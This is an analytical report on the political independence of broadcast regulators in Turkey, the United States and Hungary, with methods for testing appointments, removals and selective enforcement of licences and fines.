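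Susma24's *Heavy penalties from RTÜK* lists the sanctions for coverage of the Saraçhane protests in Istanbul and of statements by Özgür Özel, leader of the main opposition party, the CHP. RTÜK took Sözcü TV off the air for ten days. It imposed maximum fines and five programme suspensions on Halk TV and Tele 1, and a smaller fine on NOW TV. Sözcü TV would lose its licence after a second ten-day ban, so it has had to consider the risk of closure with each later broadcast.

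The fullest counts of RTÜK's sanctions come from Tuncay Keser and İlhan Taşçı, whom the opposition nominated to the regulator. Stockholm Center for Freedom reports their 2025 counts in *Turkey's broadcasting regulator imposes 99 sanctions, fines outlets $5.3 million in 2025* and, with slightly different figures, in *Turkey's broadcasting regulator targets opposition TV stations in 2025, spares pro-government outlets*.

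*Turkey's media regulator imposes $2.3 mln in fines*, from the Stockholm Center for Freedom, repeats Keser's figures for the first six months of 2026, which it took from the ANKA news agency.

| Channel | Sanctions in 2025 | What they included | Sanctions, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sözcü TV | 16 | 15 fines, 13 programme suspensions, a ten-day blackout | 3 |
| Tele 1 | 15 | 15 fines, 5 programme suspensions, a five-day blackout | not listed |
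| Halk TV | 14 | 13 fines, 8 programme suspensions; Taşçı adds ten days of stoppage | 4 |
| NOW TV | not listed | | 5 |
| All outlets | 99 | | 41 |

One sanction can combine a fine with a suspension, so the details add up to more than the totals.

News and commentary programmes drew 54 of the 99 sanctions in 2025, and 45 of those 54 (83 per cent) fell on three channels, Sözcü TV, Tele 1 and Halk TV. Both men who compiled the figures oppose RTÜK's majority, so the figures call for some care, but a member who invented a sanction would be easy to expose because the channels know what they have had to pay.

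The figures are more open to dispute as evidence of bias. In its defence, RTÜK can point to the offence named in each decision, such as inciting hatred or exceeding the limits of criticism. Channels that broadcast hours of live political argument may well break such rules more often than channels that show dramas. Only a comparison of similar broadcasts by friendly and critical stations could show whether bias explains the figures.

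Single cases can still be informative. In June 2026 RTÜK fined Sözcü TV over a live interview in which opposition leader Özel criticised the justice minister, Akın Gürlek (Turkish Minute, *Turkey's broadcast regulator fines station over main opposition leader's criticism*, 2026). An opposition member of RTÜK said the fine amounted to taking sides in a political dispute. It is hard to think of a neutral rule that would let a news channel interview an opposition leader but penalise it for the leader's opinion of a minister.

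The sanctions of early 2026 were milder. There were 39 fines and two warnings, but no suspensions or blackouts. The 30 sanctions on television were also spread over 18 stations, and NOW TV, Halk TV and Sözcü TV together received 12 of them.

RTÜK's penalties may have fallen because it became more even-handed, or because silencing its critics left it fewer breaches to punish. The government put Tele 1 under a trustee on 24 October 2025, the day police detained its editor-in-chief, and the channel received no more fines that year. Stations that have survived a blackout may also have become more cautious. DW reports that opposition broadcasters can hardly survive without advertising revenue, which a broadcast ban cuts off. A fall in penalties therefore doesn't by itself show that the regulator has recovered its independence.

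RTÜK followed the letter of the law more closely in its treatment of Açık Radyo, an independent Istanbul station. In April 2024 a guest on the station's morning programme referred to the Armenian genocide, a term the Turkish state rejects. RTÜK fined the station for inciting hatred and suspended the programme for five broadcasts. Açık Radyo paid the fine but kept the programme on air, and in July 2024 RTÜK revoked its licence. The station left FM that October and later resumed online as Apaçık Radyo.

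The defence of the revocation resembles the Hungarian one in the Klubrádió case. Turkish law provides for revoking a station's licence if it broadcasts during a suspension, as Açık Radyo plainly did. The political judgement came earlier, when RTÜK decided that a guest's choice of words about 1915 was an offence.

### The United States: a commission without a removal clause

The U.S. Code section *Federal Communications Commission* sets up the American broadcast regulator with five commissioners, whom the president appoints to five-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one party, three form a quorum, and the president picks the chair. The section has no clause on dismissal and does not call the commission independent.

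On Gilardi's questions for board members, FCC commissioners score 0.60 for length of term, 0.75 for appointment by the president and Senate together, 0.33 for the statute's silence on dismissal and 1.00 for the ban on other jobs. They score 0 for renewability, which the statute does not limit, and 0 for independence as a condition of appointment. The average is 0.45, against 0.70 for Hungary's Media Council. The index does not cover the limit on members from one party, which was the main safeguard Congress wrote into the design.

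For decades politicians and courts nevertheless treated the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) as independent. President Trump rejected that practice for all such agencies on 18 February 2025 in Executive Order 14215, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Its main provisions are these:

- Agencies must send significant regulations to the White House for review before publishing them.
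- The president's budget office can adjust how an agency spends its money, activity by activity, to advance the president's priorities, within the limits of the law.
- The budget office sets performance standards for agency heads and reports on them to the president.
- Each agency must create a post of White House liaison, and its chair must consult regularly with three White House offices.
- The president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law bind every employee, including in litigation.

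The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy and does not require White House approval of individual licence decisions. It justifies presidential control on the grounds that the president is accountable to voters. But it affects several things that Gilardi's index scores, such as the agency's obligations to the government and the control of its budget, without changing the statutes that an assessor would read.

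Brendan Carr, the FCC's chair, told a Senate hearing on 17 December 2025 that the FCC was not an independent agency because commissioners have no protection against removal without cause (quoted in Dillon, 2025, *What does it mean if the FCC isn't independent?*). Olivia Trusty, the other Republican commissioner, agreed with him (Broadband Breakfast, 2025, *Senators Press FCC Chair for First Time Since Kimmel Controversy*). When a senator pointed out that the FCC's website called it independent, staff deleted the word within minutes (TheWrap, *FCC Updates Website in Real-Time to Reflect Brendan Carr's Testimony*).

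Carr was right about the statute, but an agency without statutory protection can still decide cases on their merits. When asked whether the president was his boss, or whether he had taken orders from the White House, Carr avoided the question and said that he was "aligned with President Trump on policy" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

### Licences as a threat

The hearing followed a dispute over Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host on ABC. In September 2025 Carr suggested that the FCC might act against ABC over Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and ABC suspended the show for six days. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026), Carr warned broadcasters in March 2026 that they would lose their licences if they did not operate in the public interest, and accused them of spreading hoaxes about the strikes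 on Iran. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, replied that no licence was due for renewal until 2028.

On 23 April Kimmel joked that Melania Trump had the glow of "an expectant widow". Two days later an armed man ran past security at a dinner that the president and first lady were attending, and prosecutors charged him with attempting to assassinate the president. On 27 April Trump called on ABC to fire Kimmel. The next day the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned television stations to apply for licence renewal within a month. Their licences had between 2.5 and 5.2 years left to run, according to ABC's later court complaint (ABC, 2026).

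In a letter to senators, Carr (2026) defended the order as a step in an investigation into whether Disney, ABC's parent company, had discriminated by race or sex in employment. He had requested that investigation in March 2025, and FCC staff had found Disney's answers deficient. He denied singling Disney out, noting that the FCC had also called in the licences of another company, Bridge News, on 27 April. He accused the previous administration of the real abuse, saying it had left hundreds of licences held by the conservative broadcaster Sinclair unrenewed after pressure from Democrats.

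The dates support part of this, since the joke cannot have caused an investigation that began thirteen months earlier. They do not explain why the order came the day after the president's demand, and in July Carr himself undermined the stated reason. After ABC chose not to broadcast a primetime address by Trump live, Trump said it should lose its licences. Carr then announced that the review would take ABC's choice into account, although that choice had no connection with discrimination at work. If Carr's account of Sinclair is accurate, it suggests that licences are exposed to pressure from whichever party governs, which is an argument for more protection.

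The FCC's Media Bureau, a staff division, issued the order without a vote of the commissioners, so the party limit and the quorum did not affect it. A multi-member board can restrain its chair only on decisions that come before the board.

ABC sued in August 2026, claiming retaliation for speech protected by the First Amendment. The FCC argued that an injunction would hamper its investigation of serious allegations (MediaPost, *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*). On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan, whom President Biden had nominated, blocked the early review and wrote that this was "not a close case". The ruling is preliminary and rests on a finding that ABC is likely to win. The FCC says it expects to prevail.

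The judge refused ABC's broader request to bar the FCC from any formal or informal attempt to coerce its editorial choices. ABC had not specified what future threats it meant, according to Kunzelman and Bedayn in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. A court can block a specific formal order, but it is much harder to forbid public remarks by the FCC chair, and in September 2025 a remark was enough to take a programme off the air.

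### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

The U.S. Supreme Court ended removal protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, after the order against ABC but before the network sued. It also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on when it created independent commissions.

The FCC's statute had no clause protecting commissioners from removal, so the ruling did not change it. But the ruling ended the argument that the FCC had unwritten protection because it is structured like the FTC. It probably also stops Congress from adding written protection. The Court counted making binding rules, adjudicating cases and suing on the government's behalf as executive power, and the FCC makes rules and adjudicates cases. The Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress likely can no longer protect members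 of commissions that exercise such power.

Replacing a for-cause clause with dismissal at will would barely change Gilardi's index. It lowers the score by 0.67 ÷ 6 ÷ 5, or 0.022, in each of the blocks for the head and the board, so an index for the FTC would fall by about 0.045.

Justice Sotomayor points out in her dissent that other safeguards depend on the removal protection the Court struck down. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can get round a party limit by dismissing everyone from the other party, as happened at the FTC. She also stresses that presidents already had other means of influence, such as choosing the chair and shaping the budget. That weakens the majority's claim that removal at will is essential to accountability, but it also means the removal protection never insulated the FTC as fully as its admirers supposed.

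At the FCC, Gomez was still in office in November 2026, and welcomed the ABC ruling by calling her own agency "a paper tiger". The commission then had only three members (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*), so dismissing Gomez would leave it one short of a quorum until the Senate confirmed someone else. It is unknown whether that has influenced the president, but the Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules among the tools Congress can still use, along with requiring more than a simple majority for decisions.

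The judgment may still allow Congress to protect the heads of some AI oversight bodies from dismissal. The Court said that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers of "an investigative and informative nature". An American institute that only tested AI models and published its findings might fall into the second category. Its head would probably lose that protection if Congress let the institute fine companies or block a release.

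### Sorting the cases

| How control arose | Cases | What the statute shows | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator obeyed a harsh statute | Açık Radyo, and Klubrádió in Hungary | A lawful decision | The earlier finding of a breach |
| The appointment rule produced the majority | RTÜK; KRRiT from 2016 | Seats for the opposition, or several appointing bodies | Election results and the dates of appointments |
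| A court or the executive removed the protection | The FTC after *Slaughter*; the FCC under the 2025 order | A clause that no longer works, or no clause | Judgments and executive orders |

Turkey's RTÜK belongs in two rows of the table because the members elected by the parliamentary majority also made the finding against Açık Radyo. The FCC fits its row imperfectly because the restraint it lost in 2025 was a habit that no statute had required.

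The routes also differ in how they could be reversed. A new majority in Turkey's parliament would in time produce a new majority in RTÜK, and the next president of the United States can revoke Executive Order 14215 in a day. Restoring the FTC's protection would take a constitutional amendment or a change of position by the Supreme Court. In Poland, voters have already changed the government, but the council appointed by PiS's camp may remain until 2028 because the independence rules protect it from the new government.

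## Testing appointments and removals

Names and dates of office are public for almost every regulator, so the easiest tests of actual independence use only this information. Voting records and appointees' careers take longer to collect but give better evidence.

### Turnover and vulnerability

The two measures that Hanretty and Koop combined to estimate regulators' actual independence come from the economist Alex Cukierman and colleagues, who developed them for central banks. The turnover rate is one divided by the average tenure of a body's heads:

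turnover rate = n ÷ (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ)

Here n is the number of heads, and each t is one head's time in office in years. If heads stay five years on average, the rate is 0.2.

The vulnerability index is the share of changes of government that a change of head follows within six months:

vulnerability index = r ÷ g

Here g is the number of changes of government, and r is the number of those after which the head changed within six months. Hanretty and Koop count every election, new prime minister and change in the parties in office as a change of government, even if the same party wins the election.

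A departure soon after an election counts against the regulator even if nobody forced it. If the head's term happens to end then, the successor will look like the new government's choice. A head who resigns early to let ministers choose a replacement is deferring to them.

The turnover rate also captures interference that comes after the six-month window. In 2000, three years after taking power, Britain's Labour government declined to reappoint Bridgeman, the head of the Office of Fair Trading. Some observers said he had refused politically inspired demands for inquiries, while others said he was not up to the job. The dates alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

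Both measures assume that a long tenure indicates independence rather than obedience. Hanretty and Koop defend this assumption. They point out that 18 of the 26 heads in their sample who had served for 12 years or more worked at regulators with a vulnerability index of zero, which they take as a sign that these heads were not subservient. They also looked at individual careers, such as that of Jens Kampmann, a former Social Democrat who ran Denmark's environmental regulator from 1978 to 1990, the last eight years under Conservative-led governments.

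Kampmann's tenure is good evidence because it continued under the other side. A head who serves for 12 years under one party provides no such evidence, yet the index can still be zero because it counts each re-election as a change of government that the head survived. The defence therefore works in countries where parties alternate in power, which they did not do in Hungary between 2010 and 2026.

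### The Media Council on both measures

The president of NMHH also chaired the Media Council. The starting dates come from NMHH's *Obituary* for Annamária Szalai, NMHH's *President Ader appoints new media authority head* (2013), and Daily News Hungary's *Parliament elects Koltay new head of media authority NMHH*.

| Head | In office | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annamária Szalai | 11 August 2010 to 12 April 2013 | 2.67 | died |
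| Mónika Karas | 19 August 2013 to 31 October 2021 | 8.20 | resigned |
| András Koltay | 3 December 2021 to 1 July 2026 | 4.58 | dismissed |

The three tenures total 15.45 years, so the average is 5.15 years and the turnover rate is 0.19. At the end of 2025, when Koltay had served for 4.08 years, the rate was 0.20.

The vulnerability index was zero until 2026, because no head left in the six months after the elections of 2014, 2018 or 2022, and then rose to one in four. Magyar became prime minister on 9 May 2026, and Koltay lost the Council's chair 49 days later. Magyar then announced on Facebook that Koltay was also losing the presidency of NMHH, at Magyar's proposal (Népszava's *Felmentik az NMHH elnökét*, 2026).

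To combine the measures, Hanretty and Koop express each as a distance from its average in standard deviations, average the two distances and subtract the result from 1. A higher figure means more independence. The following figures for the Media Council use their published averages and standard deviations.

| | End of 2025 | 1 July 2026 | Average West European regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover rate | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
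| Vulnerability index | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Combined independence | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

At the end of 2025, when Fidesz had chosen every member, the Council scored as more independent than the average West European regulator. Its score fell by about one standard deviation when a new government removed those members. The 2026 drop was partly warranted, because a prime minister did remove a head halfway through a fixed term. But the measure does not record how that head was appointed.

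An assessor could have avoided this false assurance by counting only the changes of government that brought a different party to power. The Council had no such changes before 2026, so the index would have been undefined, which is less misleading than a zero.

The assessor could also start the record before the body was legally founded. Szalai took office within six months of the 2010 election, as head of an authority that had just replaced an older regulator. Treating the two regulators as one body adds a replacement in 2010, so the index at the end of 2025 would have been one in four, the same as after Koltay's removal.

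Both measures also miss cases outside Hungary. They track only the head of a body, so they would not count the dismissal of two ordinary FTC members in 2025. In Poland, Świrski lost the chair of KRRiT nineteen months after the government changed, far too late for the vulnerability index to count it.

### Resignations, reorganisations and vacancies

Some events are worth checking one by one. These checks also suit young bodies, including most AI oversight bodies.

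**Resignations before an election.** The assessor needs the dates of the resignation, the scheduled end of the term and the next election. These dates show whether an early departure let the sitting government fill a post its successor would otherwise have filled. Karas's departure, five months before the April 2022 election, fits this pattern. Maggetti's count of agency heads who leave before two thirds of their term has passed would miss this case, because Karas had served 91 per cent of the term.

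One resignation in the six months before an election is weak evidence. Karas's nine-year term included three elections, so these pre-election periods covered 18 of its 108 months, and a resignation on a random date would have had a one in six chance of falling in one of them.

A better job or a personal reason could be an innocent explanation for the departure. Hungary Today reported that Karas was expected to become vice president of the State Audit Office. That would explain the departure but not its timing, and an assessor should ask who offered the post and whether the same majority had a say in it. Similar departures from several public bodies before the same election would be much stronger evidence than a single case.

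**Terms ended by reorganisation.** To detect a dismissal by merger or abolition, the assessor needs the old and new statutes and the dates when members' mandates ended. Governments can have good reasons to merge regulators. The 2010 merger that created NMHH, for example, is plausible on technical grounds because telecoms and broadcasting overlap.

The assessor should therefore compare the duties of the old and new bodies, and ask whether the existing members could have served out their terms in the new one. If the duties are almost the same and only the people have changed, the reorganisation was probably a dismissal. In 2026 no inference was needed, because the act expressly ended the members' mandates. OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) describes dismantling the institutional foundations of Viktor Orbán's system as one of the new government's main objectives.

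A government can weaken an oversight body by leaving its seats vacant, or tilt it by filling only some of them. To check for this, the assessor needs a dated list of members and the number of seats in the statute. The Media Council had no members for 87 days in 2026, from 27 June to 22 September. The presidency of NMHH was also vacant for four months in 2013, after Szalai's death.

Vacancies often have innocent causes, such as a two-thirds rule that slows agreement or a party that delays its own nomination. It helps to know whose seat is empty, how many candidates parliament has refused for it, and whether the remaining members can make decisions. When parliament elected only five of the Council's seven members on 22 September, the speaker announced that the Council was still formed (infoGyőr, 2026).

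### Votes and party ties

If the law requires a large majority, the voting record shows whether the nominee had support outside the governing camp. Parliament elected Koltay in December 2021 by 134 votes to 5, with one abstention, according to Hungarian Politics. Only 140 of the 199 members voted, and the governing alliance had won 133 seats at the previous election. An assessor should therefore compare the votes in favour with the government's seats, not with the votes against.

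Opposition parties sometimes boycott a vote to protest against the government in general, whoever the candidate is, so a vote can also be one-sided without any objection to the candidate. Their reaction to other candidates on the same day is a useful check. In September 2026 Polyák won the Council's chair by 132 votes to 52, but Tisza's three nominees for ordinary seats each received 186 or 187 votes, with none against. Fidesz and its ally KDNP evidently objected to Polyák in particular.

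Candidates the majority rejects deserve as much attention as those it elects. In 2019, the governing party's members on the nominating committee rejected every opposition candidate for Hungary's Media Council, according to Index's *Top media authority of Hungary ruled by Fidesz for nine more years* (2019).

Party ties take the most work to establish, because the assessor has to search election results, party websites, official biographies and the press for every appointee. Index reported that three of the four members elected in 2019 had a background with Fidesz. Ágnes Hankiss had been a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, László Meszleny had been the party's communications director in the early 2000s, and Károly Szadai had been a personal assistant to the speaker of parliament, László Kövér.

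Three in four is far above the 35 per cent with governing-party ties that Ennser-Jedenastik found at the most formally independent West European agencies. But the sample is only four people. If each appointee independently had a 35 per cent chance of such a tie, three or more of the four would have one about 13 per cent of the time.

Appointees may have ties to the ruling party because a party in office for a long time has employed many of the people with relevant experience. The assessor can test this explanation by looking for appointees with ties to other parties, who should also appear if experience was the criterion. Fidesz's Council had no such appointees.

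Looking only at the chair could also have misled an assessor. Koltay was a law professor and university rector with more than 250 published articles, and the official biography listed no party post. Karas is harder to classify. As a lawyer, Karas had defended the pro-Fidesz newspaper Magyar Nemzet, which a coder could treat as a sign of closeness to the party or as ordinary legal work.

Statutory bans on party politicians do not make this search unnecessary. Hungary's 2026 law excludes anyone who was a party official or politically active in the previous five years, according to Daily News Hungary. That rule would not by itself have excluded Meszleny, whose party post dated from the early 2000s. It also did not exclude Máté Tóth, an energy lawyer whom the opposition party Mi Hazánk nominated in September 2026. Within a week of joining the Council, Tóth became the party's vice president and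 had to give up his seat.

### Ending a captured board's terms early

A new government that inherits a captured board with fixed terms must either leave it in place or break the rule meant to keep regulators independent. Hungary's government chose to break the rule.

The case for removal is that fixed terms exist to protect a regulator's independence, so they serve no purpose for a board that has none. It would also have been odd to leave the members who refused to renew Klubrádió's licence in charge of correcting that decision.

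How much Hungary gained from early removal depends on how long the old board would have lasted. The new majority could lawfully have replaced four of the board's five members in December 2028 and outvoted Koltay from then on, so early removal brought the change forward by about two and a half years. The gain was real but limited, since the Council was due to hold tenders for three Budapest frequencies in that period.

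The removal harms later boards. A member who expects the next majority to end all terms has less reason to resist the government, since following the rules no longer protects the job. Defenders of the removal can answer that Hungarian politicians had already learned this, because Fidesz replaced the regulators it inherited in 2010. That reduces the extra damage, but a convention is harder to restore once both sides have broken it.

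The government's case is weakest on who decided that the Council was captured. No court had found that it was, and the majority that made that judgment also chose the replacements.

Gentler options existed, but each had a flaw:

- **Add seats.** Enlarging the Council from five to seven members while keeping the old ones would have left Fidesz's appointees with a majority of five to two.
- **Wait for the terms to end.** This would have respected the rule fully but kept the old majority until December 2028.
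- **Ask an outside body first.** A court or an international panel could have assessed the appointments before parliament acted. This would have taken time, but it would have set a condition that a later government with bad motives might fail to meet.

The third option seems best for a country that wants to repair a regulator without making early removal routine. A law could let parliament end board members' terms early only after an independent finding that their appointments broke the rules.

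### Telling repair from recapture

Removal looks the same in both cases, so an assessor has to examine what replaces the old board. The table compares Fidesz's last Council with the new one as it stood in late November 2026.

| | Fidesz's last Council | New Council |
|---|---|---|
| Members whom opposition parties nominated | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6, with one seat vacant |
| Selection of the chair | the prime minister's nominee | open competition with public hearings |
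| Vote on the chair | 134 to 5 | 132 to 52 |
| Length of term | nine years | four years, or five for the chair |

The clearest difference is that the 2026 law reserves three of the seven seats for the opposition and three for the government side, a quota that Sorbán's account of the reform did not mention. Even with every seat filled, Tisza's three nominees and the chair would have a majority of one. Opposition members are still useful, as they have been on Turkey's RTÜK, because they see what the regulator does and can publish it.

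The quota guarantees the opposition a nomination, but the nominee still needs a two-thirds vote in parliament, and Tisza has used this requirement to block candidates. According to Gondola's *Nem támogatták a Fidesz jelöltjét a médiatanácsba* (2026), parliament twice refused the first nominees of Fidesz and KDNP, then accepted KDNP's replacement, István Boór-Gőblyös, in October. The committee rejected Fidesz's second candidate, Beatrix Siklósi. On 23 November it also rejected the third, the university lecturer József Perlaky-Papp, by four votes to four with three abstentions, and parliament refused him the next day. Grica's *Egypárti médiakontroll kiépítésével vádolja a Tiszát Szentkirályi Alexandra* (2026) reports that Alexandra Szentkirályi of Fidesz then accused Tisza of building one-party control of the media.

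Tisza explained similar refusals at the Independent Public Media Board, which oversees public broadcasting. Márk Radnai, a Tisza politician, said the party would not accept candidates who had taken an active part in the propaganda of the previous 16 years (Népszava's *Megválasztották a Független Közmédia Testület szakmai és kormánypárti tagjait*, 2026). The election of Boór-Gőblyös, a former head of Hungarian Radio whom the committee backed unanimously, fits that account because it shows that Tisza will accept some of its main opponents' nominees. Still, a majority that decides which opposition candidates are respectable has a good deal of influence over who fills the opposition's seats. It should have to publish a reason for each refusal so that outsiders can check whether it holds its own nominees to the same standard.

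In the open competition for the chair, eleven candidates presented their plans at public hearings, and professional organisations backed four of them, including Polyák. The committee's members of parliament voted only on those four (Gondola's *Polyák Gábor javasolták a médiatanács elnökének*, 2026). The organisations could therefore block an unqualified loyalist, though Tisza's votes decided which of the four won. An assessor should find out who chooses the professional organisations, because a majority that picks them also controls the shortlist.

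The shorter terms lower the score on Gilardi's index by about 0.03 and tie the ordinary members closely to the electoral cycle. Members elected in September 2026 will finish in September 2030, a few months after the next election is due, so the winner will be able to replace most of the Council without ending anyone's term early. This removes much of the temptation to repeat the early removals of 2026, but a party with two thirds of the seats in parliament can also expect a Council sympathetic to it every four years.

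On this evidence the new Council is less partisan than the old one, although the governing party, Tisza, still holds a majority. Tisza would keep that majority if Fidesz were given its seat, so the longer the seat stays empty, the harder it is to describe the change as a repair.

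## Testing licences, fines and other decisions

An assessor can learn from appointment records who was in a position to favour the government, but has to examine the body's decisions to find out whether they did. Selective enforcement can be detected only by comparing how the body treated different parties that had done the same thing.

### Listing every comparable case

An assessor who starts with well-known cases is selecting the ones that look like bias, because newspapers report when a station critical of the government loses its licence but seldom when one keeps it. It is better to decide which kinds of cases to include before looking at any outcomes, and then collect every case that fits. The rule might cover every radio licence that came up for renewal within a five-year period at a station with a repeat breach on record. It should also cover applications that the regulator never decided,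 because delay can do as much harm as refusal.

Someone who does not know the outcomes should then classify the stations as friendly or critical based on their owners or their income from state advertising. Otherwise a station may count as critical merely because the regulator fined it.

A count of fines alone can mislead in either direction. NMHH's *comments may be made on the draft invitation to tenders*, a notice of one week's decisions, lists fines on the operators of the television channel TV2, for surreptitious advertising, and the radio station Karc FM, for breach of contract. Both outlets are pro-government, so the Media Council did penalise its political allies, but neither fine concerned political content, and a fine is a much smaller penalty than losing a frequency.

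The files can be hard to get. In summer 2012 the Media Council found a winner in only half of a large batch of radio tenders and rejected the bids in the other half for formal faults. Some bidders had not signed or numbered blank back pages, a requirement that was not clear from the call for tenders, according to Nagy's *Frekvenciaosztogatás*. Mérték doubted that the winners had met it either, and asked to see the bids from nearly twenty successful tenders of the same period. The Council did not answer and two courts refused the request, but in spring 2015 the Curia ruled in Mérték's favour.

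The files showed that the Council had rejected some bids for failing formal requirements that it did not enforce against the winners. Nagy does not say how many winning bids had faults. This is still stronger evidence of selective enforcement than anything in the Klubrádió judgments, because the Council treated bidders differently under the same rule in the same period.

### Comparing outcomes for the same breach

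In an invented example, 40 radio stations have a repeat breach on file, and the regulator refuses to renew nine of their licences.

| | Refused | Renewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical stations | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Friendly stations | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| All | 9 | 31 | 40 |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if politics played no part. It holds the totals fixed and treats every set of nine refused stations as equally likely. There are 273,438,880 ways to choose nine stations from 40. In 2,519,400 of them, eight of the nine are critical, and in another 167,960 all nine are. Together these make up 0.98 per cent of the total, so chance alone would produce a gap this large against critical stations about 1 per cent of the time. An assessor equally interested in a gap against friendly stations should double the figure to 2 per cent.

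The p-value is the chance that an even-handed regulator would produce a gap at least this large, not the chance that the regulator is even-handed. Someone who tests twenty kinds of decision should expect about one p-value below 5 per cent by luck, even if the regulator is even-handed.

Few regulators have 40 comparable cases. With only five critical and five friendly stations, two refusals would both fall on critical stations 22 per cent of the time by chance. Klubrádió's complaint rested on three other broadcasters that had kept their licences despite repeat breaches. With one refusal among four stations, chance would pick Klubrádió one time in four, so no statistical test could have supported its complaint. Mérték Media Monitor (2024) cites an investigation by the newspaper Népszava that found at least two such renewals, one of them for Inforádió, a talk station that competed with Klubrádió.

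### Whether conduct explains the gap

A regulator that ignored politics could produce the same result. Suppose that 18 of the 40 breaches were serious, 16 of them at critical stations and two at friendly ones, and that the regulator refused half of the stations with serious breaches and none of the others. It would refuse eight critical stations and one friendly one, as in the table. The gap disappears when the assessor compares only the stations with serious breaches. The assessor needs an independent scale of seriousness, because the regulator's own labels may be biased.

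Biased monitoring can hide unequal treatment. Suppose that 20 critical and 20 friendly stations all file their reports late, but the regulator checks every critical station and only five friendly ones. It then refuses renewal to 40 per cent of the stations it catches in each group, which is eight critical stations and two friendly ones. Refusal rates would look equal among recorded breaches, even though the regulator refused renewal to four times as many critical stations for the same breach.

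A biased regulator may impose harsher average penalties on its friends, because it overlooks all but their worst breaches. *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions* (Gordon, 2009) uses this idea to test American prosecutors for bias. Biased prosecutors will file weaker cases against political opponents than against allies, so the opponents they prosecute should receive lighter sentences on average. According to Good Authority, a political science site, Gordon found a good deal of evidence for this pattern under both the Clinton and the George W. Bush administrations. An assessor of a broadcast regulator could similarly compare how often courts overturn penalties against critical and friendly stations.

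A regulator's monitoring is easiest to check when the rule it enforces produces dated records. Klubrádió's breaches, for example, concerned monthly quota reports. An assessor who had every station's filing dates could count the late reports without relying on the regulator's findings.

Regulators can also decide for themselves which cases are comparable. American law requires television and radio stations that give airtime to one election candidate to offer the same to rivals. But the FCC will enforce the rule differently in the two media, according to NewscastStudio's *FCC's selective enforcement of equal time rule raises questions about political motivations* (2026). Brendan Carr said this was because television broadcasters had misinterpreted earlier FCC decisions in a way that radio stations had not. That may be true, but American talk radio is largely conservative and several late-night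 television hosts are prominent critics of the president, so the distinction has a political effect whatever its purpose. An assessor should group cases by the text of the rule and ask the regulator to justify any narrower grouping.

### Studies of licence awards

Mérték Media Monitor classified the results of all 64 radio tenders that the Media Council concluded in 2021 and 2022.

| Winner | Tenders |
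|---|---|
| Karc FM, owned by the pro-government foundation KESMA | 16 |
| Rádió 1 and Best FM, music networks with government ties | 7 |
| Religious stations | 21 |
| Others | 9 |
| No winner | 11 |

Pro-government stations won 23 of the 53 tenders that had a winner, or 43 per cent. The division between pro-government stations and the "others" is not clear-cut. Mérték calls the others independent, but they include Sportrádió, whose owner it says has excellent ties to the government.

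As with Mérték's count for 2018 to 2021, the larger difficulty is that most of these tenders, 88 per cent, had a single applicant. Mérték blames the Council for this, arguing that everyone had known since 2010 who would win. The few contested tenders are more informative. Karc FM faced a rival in only six tenders after its launch in 2016 and won all six. In its subjective assessment of the programme plans, the Council typically gave Karc FM all eight points and the rival none. If Karc FM had had an even chance in each contest, it would have won all six 1.6 per cent of the time. The rivals were mostly religious stations, which the Council also tended to favour, so these contests provide little evidence of how it treated critical stations.

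Changes to a licence after its award can matter as much as the award itself. In 2011 Lánchíd Rádió, then part of a right-wing media group, won four local frequencies, which Nagy attributes to its promises of local programming. Within months the Council let the station broadcast its Budapest programme on all four. This made the four local licences extensions of the Budapest one, so they no longer counted towards the legal limit on the number of stations per owner.

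Lánchíd Rádió later provided a rare natural test because its politics changed but its format did not. Its owner, Lajos Simicska, broke with Viktor Orbán in February 2015, and the station became critical. In two Budapest tenders after the break, the Council chose companies from the new media group forming around Fidesz. This is consistent with political favouritism, but it would be much stronger evidence if it were clear that Lánchíd Rádió had bid for those frequencies.

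A more rigorous study comes from Brazil, where the Ministry of Communications selects applicants for community radio licences without competitive bidding. The stations have a range of about a kilometre. In *Controlling the Airwaves*, Boas and Hidalgo (2011) matched the names on licence applications with those of city council candidates, and found 716 candidates who had applied after standing for election. They compared candidates who had narrowly won a seat with those who had narrowly missed one, because luck largely decides such close results. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, since the two groups differ in many ways, such as the size of their towns.

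The ministry approved about 16 per cent of applications from narrow losers. Winning a seat raised the approval rate by 14 to 27 percentage points, depending on how close an election had to be to be included. The highest estimate rests on only 33 candidates, and two of the four estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though all four are positive. Boas and Hidalgo found no such advantage for the eventual winners in applications approved before the elections, which makes it less likely that the winners were simply better applicants.

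They attribute the effect to bargaining, in which members of the federal Congress help a local ally's application in return for political support. They also suspect that officials sometimes left office-holders' applications pending to avoid rejecting them. The study measures the value of holding office rather than of belonging to the governing party, and a ministry made the decisions, not an independent regulator. The method would still work on a regulator wherever a close vote decides who has political influence.

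*Unveiling the Political Influence in Brazil's Community Radio Licensing* (2024) makes a simpler comparison and reports that applications backed by a member of Congress were 2.14 times more likely to succeed. This is weaker evidence of favouritism, because politicians may choose to back applications that would have succeeded anyway.

### Studies of investigations and penalties

Firms that support one party may break the law more or less often than firms that support the other. Steel's *Partisan bias in securities enforcement* dealt with this problem by following firms as control of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) passed from one party to the other. If the firms' conduct does not change at the same time, a change in how the SEC treats them points to politics.

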